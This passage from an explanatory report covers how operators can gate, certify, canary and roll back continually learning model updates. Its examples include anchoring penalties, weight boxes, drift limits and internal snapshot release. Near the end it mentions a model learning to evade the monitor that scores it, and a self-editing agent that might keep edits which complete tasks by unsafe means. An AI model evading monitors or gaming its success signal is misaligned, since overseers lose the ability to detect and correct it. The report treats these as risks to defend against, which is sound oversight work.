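| Qwen, legal | 24.0% | 9.5% | 2.2% |
| Qwen, policy | 9.7% | 21.8% | 1.6% |
| Llama, medical | 25.2% | 15.9% | 5.2% |
| Llama, legal | 22.3% | 15.6% | 3.1% |
| Llama, policy | 7.6% | 30.5% | 2.7% |

Average scores often hid the changes. Qwen's medical update switched 7.7% of decisions outside medicine from right to wrong or wrong to right, but accuracy there rose by only 1.1 points because the switches mostly cancelled out.

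The policy update leaked so much partly because the business category was always option C in the training data, which taught the model to prefer C on unrelated questions. Shuffling the options reduced Qwen's leakage from 21.8% to 7.9%. That is still far above the 0.7% of decisions that changed when the researchers reran the same model with its inputs grouped differently.

This is a problem for anyone who approves a class of updates from its description. Two methods of predicting which outside decisions would change did little better than chance. One used a language model to judge whether a question fell within the update's stated scope, and the other measured similarity to the training data. For the medical and legal updates, the incumbent's uncertainty predicted the changes well, since nearly tied decisions changed most easily. A trial run of the update that took little compute usually did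 better still. Even with such a forecast, the developer would have had to declare 19–40% of all traffic to keep leakage to 5%.

### Anchoring the candidate to the incumbent

Anchoring adds a penalty to the training objective:

task loss + β × KL(incumbent, candidate).

The KL divergence compares the two versions' answer probabilities, averaged over a sample of ordinary prompts, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The answer to a prompt can change only if the divergence on that prompt is at least g²/2, where g is the gap between the incumbent's probabilities for its two most probable answers. A divergence of 0.02 might be enough to change the answer if the gap is 0.2, but a gap of 0.8 requires at least 0.32. Keeping the divergence small therefore protects all but the closest decisions.

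With anchoring at a suitable strength, all six updates in the table received certificates for 5% leakage after 200 to 1,750 inputs, while none did without it. The result held when Usama and Qadir retrained the six updates and tested them on questions they had set aside. Anchoring preserved the large policy change but reduced Qwen's small medical gain from 2.8 points to between 1.5 and 2.2. Shrinking the adapter instead was less effective. At a quarter of its size, leakage was still 4.4–7.5%, and about half of the intended policy change was lost.

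Even with anchoring, updates to all the weights could be certified only when the training steps were very small, and no update to a third model, Mistral-7B, earned a 5% certificate in most trials. The anchoring prompts also had to match the format of the traffic they were meant to protect.

Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with checkable answers needed no anchoring to keep leakage on multiple-choice questions to 0.8–2.0% in the two main models. But it changed the substance of 9–12% of their short factual answers, compared with about 5% from simply rerunning the old model. Composer also learns by reinforcement, but from long sessions with users, which Usama and Qadir did not test. A useful region would be hard to declare for Composer because its updates draw on whatever users did in the last few hours, and a region called "programming requests" would contain nearly all its traffic.

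### What a leakage certificate leaves open

No update earned a certificate on open-ended chat, which is how most people use language models. Rerunning the unchanged model with inputs grouped differently altered the substance of 21% of Qwen's responses and 11% of Llama's, as judged by another model. Tiny numerical differences can change one word early in a response, which changes the rest. Ordinary updates altered 40–51% of responses, and anchored ones altered 23–40%. A test can't show that an update changed fewer than 5% of responses when random variation alone changes more. Software that gives identical results however it groups the inputs would remove some of this variation, but a tiny random change to the weights still altered 23–28% of responses.

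Where certificates are possible, they limit only average leakage. One anchored update leaked 5.3% overall but changed about 90% of the answers in one group of factual questions. The danger is greater for rare requests. If requests for help with weapons make up 0.1% of traffic, an update could turn every refusal into compliance and add only 0.1 percentage points to leakage. Usama and Qadir recommend certifying important groups separately. In their test of 720 unsafe prompts, the medical update changed the decision to refuse or comply on 1.4–2.1% of them, slightly more than rerunning the old model did. Anchoring made no measurable difference.

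A certificate also doesn't show that the changes inside the region are good. A medical update could change only the model's medical answers and still make its advice dangerous, so the plan also needs ordinary tests of accuracy and safety within the region. Even if an update passes these tests, an operator might start with a limited rollout.

### Proving that a whole region of weights is safe

An envelope certificate comes after training, and every update needs its own. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that completes the proof before training. It computes a box around the current weights, giving each weight a lowest and a highest permitted value, and proves that every model inside the box meets a requirement such as 90% accuracy on an earlier task. If training moves a weight outside its range, the software resets it to the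 nearest limit. The guarantee holds whatever data or training method produced the update, so it is a natural basis for approving a whole class of updates.

The proof tracks ranges of values through the network. Suppose an input of 2 is multiplied by two weights in turn, each between 0.9 and 1.1. After the first, the value is between 1.8 and 2.2, and after the second, between 1.62 and 2.42. If the model gives the right answer even in the worst case, it gives the right answer for all weights in the box. An algorithm enlarges the box as long as enough test examples pass this check.

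Testing on a sample adds uncertainty, so with 1,000 examples, the worst-case accuracy on the sample has to be about 93.9% to guarantee 90% in general with 95% confidence. For a series of tasks, the software computes a box for each and keeps the weights inside the region where all the boxes overlap, so each new task can only shrink the room for learning.

The ranges widen from layer to layer, and the calculation overstates them because it ignores how values inside the network depend on one another. In deep networks, this can leave the early layers almost no freedom to change. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested a small network that recognises handwritten digits and the final layer of a larger image classifier. They also trained single layers to classify text using the frozen outputs of commercial language models. The method usually did about as well as ordinary ways of preventing forgetting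 and also guaranteed a minimum accuracy, though this was lower than the accuracy achieved. Nobody has shown useful guarantees of this kind for all the weights of a large language model.

A box can also be large in directions that don't help the model learn the next task. In one digit experiment, a model confined to its box reached only 20% accuracy on the next task. When the researchers shaped the box with a little data from that task, accuracy rose to 73%. A continually learning model often doesn't have that data in advance. The guarantee also covers only the stated requirement, so a box that preserves accuracy on hate speech doesn't necessarily preserve refusals.

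### Learning inside the rounding error

*In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also confines each weight to a range, but the range comes from the way models are compressed. A 4-bit model stores each weight as one of 16 levels, multiplied by a scale shared by a block of weights. If three neighbouring levels are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30, any weight between 0.15 and 0.25 rounds to 0.20. In-cell learning moves weights only within these intervals, called cells, so a weight can go from 0.20 to 0.23 and still round to the released value.

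The method computes each weight as

released value + room × tanh(learned value).

Each weight's room to move is the distance to the nearer edge of its cell, minus a small safety margin. Because tanh always lies between −1 and 1, training can't push a weight out of its cell. The update is a separate file, and removing it restores the original model exactly. In tests on published 4-bit models, the method stored 83–99% of a set of real facts.

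This proves that the released file can be recovered, but not that the updated model behaves like the released one. Liu and colleagues explicitly don't claim that tests of the release carry over to the updated model. They took one update that had gone wrong in training and moved it back into the cells, so that every weight was within its limits. A regulator who approved every update inside the cells would have approved this one, but the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was about 2.1 million, compared with less than 30 for a working model.

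An operator can get equally exact recovery by keeping an adapter detached or saving the old file. But the cells seem to have a further benefit, since moving an ordinary update into them reduced the damage to the model's predictions on other text in all sixteen runs that recorded both stages and trained normally.

The room also runs out when each update builds on the last. After a weight moves from 0.20 to 0.23, the nearer edge is only 0.02 away instead of 0.05. In models with 1.7 billion weights, each update left 78–85% of the remaining room. At 80%, about 11% is left after ten updates, which takes about two days for a model that updates every five hours. The operator can then round the weights again to get fresh cells, but this produces a new file. In the experiments, 1–35% of the stored codes changed. From then on, the cells limit movement away from the new version, not the original.

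### Why small changes need a lifetime limit

If each update may change 5% of decisions outside its region, many permitted updates can together change almost every decision. Usama and Qadir prove a limit on the total. If the first and last versions decide differently on an input, at least one update in between must have changed that decision. So the share of all traffic that falls outside every declared region and gets a different decision than it did originally is at most the sum of the updates' leakages. At 5% per update, the sum reaches 100% after 20 updates, and the limit no longer restricts the total change. With one update every five hours, this happens in just over four days.

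Stricter limits on single updates don't solve this. For the total to stay below 5% over a year, each of the 1,752 updates could leak only about 0.003%. Random variation alone changed 0.4–1.2% of multiple-choice decisions in the models that Usama and Qadir tested, so a test would have to remove that variation to confirm such a low figure.

The sum is a worst case, because updates may change the same decisions or reverse one another. Comparing the newest version directly with the original gives a better estimate. The researchers applied four updates in a row and measured the drift outside all the declared regions:

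| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Drift after four ordinary updates | 19.0% | 41.1% |
| Drift after four anchored updates | 4.3% | 5.8% |
| Limit for anchored updates, adding up the four certificates | 12.0% | 17.6% |
| Limit for anchored updates, comparing directly with the original | 5.2% | 6.8% |

As with Lonkar's gate, the plan should therefore use the version that people last reviewed as a fixed reference. It should limit the model's total distance from that version as well as the size of each step. Comparing the current model directly with the reviewed version takes about as much data after 1,000 updates as after four, provided the operator can still run the reviewed version.

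The declared regions also accumulate across updates. The four in this experiment contained about 41% of the traffic, and the drift limit doesn't apply inside any of them. After enough updates, the regions could cover everything the model does, and a limit on drift outside them would restrict nothing. The plan needs a maximum for their combined size, and its tests inside the regions should also compare the updated model with the reviewed version.

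Wrong certificates also accumulate, as false commits do in PACE. Usama and Qadir therefore make each test stricter than the last, so that the total chance of a wrong certificate over the model's whole life stays within 5%. The 100th test is allowed only about a three-in-a-million chance of error, so it needs roughly four times as much data as a single test at 5%. Each test also needs fresh data, as in a pre-approval gate.

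An approval should also expire after a fixed time, even if the model has barely changed, because the certificate describes only the mix of traffic during the test. If some kinds of request later become twice as common, the share of traffic with leaked changes can double.

When the model reaches any of these limits, people must review the current version as a whole and either accept it as the new reference or have the operator restore the old one. If software could make that decision, it could move the reference a little after every update, and the model would never reach a limit.

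## How can gating and rollback be combined?

An operator has options between blocking an unapproved update and releasing it to everyone. The operator can limit how many users receive the update, make the update easy to detach, restrict the tasks it handles, or keep it inside the company. Each option leads to a design that uses both a gate and rollback.

### Shadow testing, then a canary release

A cautious release combines a shadow test, in which the candidate also answers live requests but users see only the incumbent's answers, with a canary release:

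1. The candidate passes its offline tests.
2. It runs in shadow while the incumbent serves everyone.
3. A reviewer reads the results and decides whether users may receive it.
4. If so, it serves a canary group, for example 1% of users.
5. The operator raises the share in stages, and sends everyone back to the incumbent if an alarm goes off.

Shadow testing addresses faults that appear only with real requests or on real servers. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) recommends it for every change, from new weights to new hardware, because live traffic has batch sizes and prompt lengths that a fixed set of test prompts lacks. In *Harbormaster*, Sharma (2026) describes a drill, using invented data, on a system that detects false position reports from ships. A candidate with a bug in the code that prepared live data passed the offline test with a perfect score. In shadow testing,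 its scores differed from the incumbent's by 0.61 on average, far above the limit of 0.05. Because the limit measures only the size of the difference, it would also stop a large improvement.

A shadow test can reveal some harmful updates before they harm anyone. The service in the earlier example has 100 million conversations a day, 10,000 of them harmful, and an imperfect monitor. If the candidate shadows 10% of the traffic, the monitor raises about 500 correct flags and 10,000 false ones a day. With hourly counts and one false alarm a year, the earlier formula gives a detection delay of about 17 hours, during which no user sees a harmful answer from the candidate.

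The test can't show how users would have reacted to the candidate, though. The candidate answers each message in a conversation that the incumbent has shaped, so a bad habit that builds up over many turns may never appear. Agents are even harder to test this way, because the operator can't let the candidate delete files or send emails, and the candidate can't continue the task realistically without the results of those actions. Lonkar still suggests a shadow mode, or approval of each action, for agents that can change records, and thinks a canary may be enough for agents that only read. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, likewise recommend silent trials in hospitals, which reveal a system's errors without affecting patients.

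### What a canary buys

A canary exposes a few users to the faults that remain. Suppose the same harmful update gets through the shadow test, and complaints set off an alarm once it has harmed 400 people:

| Share of traffic | Time until the alarm | Harmed before the alarm | Harmed during a further day of reverting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 58 minutes | 400 | 10,000 |
| 10% | 9.6 hours | 400 | 1,000 |
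| 1% | 4 days | 400 | 100 |

The canary reduces the total number harmed from 10,400 to 500 by limiting harm during the response. The number harmed before detection stays the same. Reverting should also be faster, since the incumbent is still running and the operator only has to redirect requests to it.

This benefit disappears if the canary ends too early. After two days at 1%, the update has harmed 200 people without setting off the alarm. If the operator then releases it to everyone, the alarm goes off about half an hour later, and the update harms 10,000 people during the day it takes to revert. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) advises sending 5–10% of traffic to a new prompt for 24–48 hours. At 5%, this update would set off the alarm in 19 hours, but one that harmed people a tenth as often would take eight days.

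Unrelated complaints lengthen the canary much further. With 50,000 of them a day, the operator needed 2.4 days to notice this update at full traffic. A 1% canary would need about 236 days, and the update would harm roughly 24,000 people either way. Nobody would run a canary that long, so the faulty update would reach everyone unless the operator had a clearer signal than total complaints.

A canary reduces the number of people harmed before detection when the delay depends on time rather than the number of cases. If every harm took three weeks to be reported, a full release would harm 210,000 people before the first report, while a 1% canary would harm 2,100, provided it ran for the full three weeks. A canary also reduces the number harmed by faults that are obvious at once, such as CrowdStrike's crashes.

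A canary is unlikely to catch a rare disaster. Suppose an update causes a disaster in one of every 100 million conversations. A four-day canary at 1% covers four million conversations, so there is only about a 4% chance that one occurs during the canary. If none does, the operator releases the update to everyone, and a disaster is likely within a day or two.

Continual learning adds two difficulties. If a model updates every five hours, 19 more candidates are ready before a four-day canary ends, so the operator has to batch them or run many canaries at once. The traffic may also be changing during the comparison, as Sadeghian and colleagues point out, and the same change may have corrupted the data the new version learned from.

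A comparison between versions can also go wrong if a model changes during testing. In the experiments for *Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer* (2026), an automatic file migration that no operator had requested replaced the weights used by two of the versions being tested. The paper recommends recording which model produced each response and excluding any run in which the model changed.

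### Six versions in live service

The most detailed measurements of staged weight updates come from Keeta, the food-delivery service of the Chinese company Meituan. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei et al., 2026) describes a customer-service model with 31 billion weights that learns from its own mistakes. Each candidate update must score at least as well as the deployed version on a simulated test, which had 559 cases in the paper's experiments. A candidate that passes then serves part of the live traffic alongside OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the model it is meant to replace, and a person decides whether to promote it. The previous version remains available as a fallback.

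The offline score is the average of the percentage of cases handled correctly and the percentage of cases without a confirmed error. Satisfaction is the share of customer ratings of four or five stars.

| Version | In service, 2026 | Offline score | Satisfaction compared with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 30 July to 11 August | 93.29 | −4.6 points |
| Update 1 | 11 to 18 August | 94.39 | −8.0 points |
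| Update 2 | 18 to 27 August | 94.93 | −4.9 points |
| Update 3 | 27 August to 4 September | 95.42 | −3.1 points |
| Update 4 | 10 to 24 September | 95.53 | +0.3 points |
| Update 5 | 5 to 15 October | 96.07 | +1.7 points |

The offline score rose with every update, but the satisfaction gap widened after the first one and did not close until September. The offline score alone would not have revealed this. Ratings were sparse in the early periods, so some of the change in the gap may be due to chance, and the last two differences are not statistically significant. But comparing the two models over the same days removes the effect of changes that applied to both, such as new company policies.

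The choice of offline score also mattered. In a separate experiment, another training method produced a model that handed customers to human staff in its first reply. Because it did so little, it had confirmed errors in 1.88% of cases, slightly fewer than update 5. But it handled only 15.1% of cases correctly, so its combined score, an average of the two measures, was 56.61. With an average, though, a gain on one measure can hide a loss on the other. Update 5's rate of correctly handled cases was 1.07 points lower than update 4's, but it passed because its error rate fell by 2.14 points.

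The table covers only promoted versions, so it doesn't show how often the gate accepts harmful candidates or rejects good ones. The versions also entered service 7 to 25 days apart, which left far more time for live comparison than a five-hour cycle would.

Other accounts from 2026 concern ordinary releases or changes to text. Roblox, a games platform, ran a new search model in shadow for a week to check its speed and reliability. It then tested one of the model's functions for four days, with 10% of traffic in each group, and plays that began with a search rose by 0.34% per user (*Search-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Component Query Understanding in Roblox Game Search* (2026)). *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a conversational assistant whose operators first replayed requests without showing users the answers, then ran a small canary, then expanded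 by region and language. LinkedIn's support agent revises its own prompts and search settings in cycles of hours to days, and each revision must pass offline checks and a staged rollout (*Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (2026)).

Some published canary rollouts have never handled live traffic. Sharma's canary returned all traffic to the old model when a drill injected an alarm at the 25% stage, but the real service could run only one version at a time. *Conservative Meta-Agent Search* (2026), on automated trading, simulates its canary and specifies human sign-off but does not test the sign-off. According to the paper, sign-off is more likely to become a formality when reviewers approve most candidates.

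### An adapter that serves on probation

A canary limits how many people receive an update, whereas a provisional adapter makes the update easy to remove:

1. The operator trains the update as an adapter on the last approved weights, then freezes it.
2. If the adapter passes automatic tests, it starts serving at once.
3. A reviewer examines it, together with evidence from its first days in use.
4. If the reviewer refuses or misses a deadline, the operator detaches it.
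5. If the reviewer approves, the operator merges it into the main weights, tests the result and keeps a copy of the old weights.

With this approach, users get improvements and repairs immediately, and unreviewed changes don't become permanent by default. But until the reviewer decides, users have no more protection than under post-hoc rollback with an automatic gate.

Fast updates complicate the design, since a five-hour cycle produces almost five more adapters during a one-day review. If the operator trains each adapter separately on the approved weights, the adapters may interfere with each other when combined. In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) merged four public adapters into a small Llama model, and its score fell by 10.5 percentage points on school mathematics and by 18.3 on programming. Combining them at half strength kept the scores within a standard error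 of the original model's, though this may also weaken what each adapter taught. The operator should therefore test again after merging, although the adapters in this study were not successive updates to one model. Aharon and colleagues also found public adapters that didn't match the base model's version, so a release system should check for a match before merging.

The operator could instead keep training a single adapter. In *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), each candidate starts from the previous release's adapter and also trains on a quarter of each earlier release's records to reduce forgetting. After more than 2,000 training records, the software automatically moves the accumulated learning into the main weights. In a provisional design, it would have to pause before this step and wait for a person.

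*Macaron-V1* (2026) provides another part of the design by freezing the base model and exporting each update as an immutable adapter version. *Instruction-Level Weight Shaping* (2025) offers a close equivalent for text. Accepted edits to an agent's instructions take effect, and administrators can revert them with one click during a set period. When the instructions grow too long, the system trains them into the weights offline. An edit that nobody examines stays in place in this system, whereas the fourth step above would remove it. For weight updates, the whole sequence from provisional adapter to approved merge appears to exist only as a design.

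### Immediate updates for low-stakes uses

An operator can also let an unapproved version do some kinds of work but not others:

1. Before testing any update, staff sort the model's uses by the worst permanent harm each could do.
2. A new version that passes automatic tests immediately takes over low-stakes uses, such as drafting text that the user will check.
3. The last approved version goes on handling the rest, such as payments, deletions and medical questions.
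4. The new version takes over those uses only after a person approves it. For some irreversible actions, a person also signs off each one.

Lonkar likewise assigns risk levels before evaluation, so that staff can't relax the requirements after seeing a good score.

This design addresses residual harm without delaying most uses. In the earlier worked example, gating every use was worthwhile only if a harmful update left more than $4.15 million of residual harm. Suppose all such harm comes from uses that account for 2% of the model's value and 2% of its hourly damage. Gating only those uses cuts the loss on good updates from about $80,000 to $1,600, and the gate becomes worthwhile once residual harm exceeds about $430,000.

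An update can be high-stakes even if it can be undone. The platform in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) treats changes to weights, prompts, tools and skills as separate types. It can undo a weight update by returning to the previous adapter, but it still requires a person to approve the update, because the model that judges such updates can fail without any sign of error. *ANNEAL* (2026), which edits an agent's symbolic procedures, sends a change to a person for approval if its impact is high or confidence in it is low. It approves other changes automatically, and both kinds then go through a canary test and monitoring.

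Operators can also reduce the number of weight updates that need review. In *Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer*, each cycle tries a prompt change first, then an adapter, and edits the weights only if these easier changes aren't enough. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026), about lending decisions, rules out weight updates altogether. It argues that reviewers expect a change to have a named cause, a test, an approver and a way to undo it, and that a weight update doesn't naturally come with these.

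The remaining danger is that staff misclassify a use or that a use changes. A user who starts with a shopping list may later ask about a drug dose, and a routine code suggestion may contain a security hole. The unapproved version can also affect high-stakes work indirectly if it writes notes that the approved version reads. Chen and colleagues add that success in one setting is evidence of usefulness, not permission for wider use. A reviewer can learn little about how a version would handle payments from its record on shopping lists.

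### A learning copy inside the company

In the fourth design, no user outside the company receives a model that is still learning:

1. The developer keeps one copy that learns continually from internal work.
2. At intervals, it saves a frozen snapshot.
3. Staff evaluate the snapshot, and a person approves or refuses it.
4. Users receive the approved snapshot, which stays frozen until the next one replaces it.

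If users get only reviewed snapshots, the released model is again the one that was tested, and the internal copy can keep learning during reviews. If the developer takes a snapshot every two weeks and spends a week reviewing it, users are between one and three weeks behind the internal copy. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* predicts that developers who keep unbounded learners internal will release snapshots about as often as they can evaluate them thoroughly, and suggests that only highly trusted partners would have access to the learning copy. Both points are forecasts rather than descriptions of a working system.

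The design shifts much of the risk to the developer's internal use of the model. The internal copy is the newest and least reviewed version, and staff may use it to write security software, run experiments or train its successors. This resembles a canary release to a few thousand users who can give the model unusually powerful access. The post leaves open whether continual learning will do more harm through internal or external use. Anthropic gates one internal use by waiting 14 days before it uses a new model for capabilities research.

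Refusing a snapshot doesn't change the internal copy it came from. If the snapshot has a dangerous habit, the internal copy probably has it too, and staff are still using that copy. The developer therefore needs checkpoints, monitoring and a rollback procedure for the internal copy. Faults may also spread between copies that share memory or weight updates. The post warns that a model that learns from a monitor's scores would in effect be trained to evade the monitor. It suggests updating the model on an output only after the monitor has approved it, so that the model learns nothing from rejected outputs.

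*Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) instead separates learning from work by time. The agent works with fixed weights during the day and edits them at night, then tests the edit and keeps or withdraws it before the next day's work. The only outside signal is whether the agent completed a task, so an edit that led it to complete more tasks by unsafe means could be kept. A developer releasing snapshots would need broader tests and a reviewer other than the model itself.

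### Matching the policy to the update

A weight update to a general assistant can fit several rows of the table below, because it affects everything the assistant is used for. The operator should then follow the strictest of those rows, or restrict the model's permissions until a less strict row applies.

| Effects | Detection | Worst harm | Urgency | Policy | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Hours | Small | Any | Release at once, with rollback ready | Waiting costs more than the harm it would prevent |
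| Reversible | Hours or days | Large, because many users would be affected | Low | Shadow test, approval, then canary | The canary limits harm while the operator reverts |
| Reversible | Weeks | Moderate | Low | Pre-approval gate with tests for slow harms | A short canary would end before the harm appeared |
| Permanent in a few known uses | Any | Large | Low | Immediate release for other uses, sign-off for these | Most users get the update without waiting |
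| Permanent | Weeks or never | Catastrophic | Low | Pre-approval gate, with learning confined to an internal copy | Rollback would come too late |
| Reversible | Hours | Moderate | High, because the update repairs a harmful fault | Provisional adapter after automatic tests | Waiting prolongs the fault, and a bad repair is easy to detach |
| Permanent | Any | Catastrophic | High, for the same reason | Switch off the affected function, then review the repair | This stops the harm without relying on an unreviewed update |
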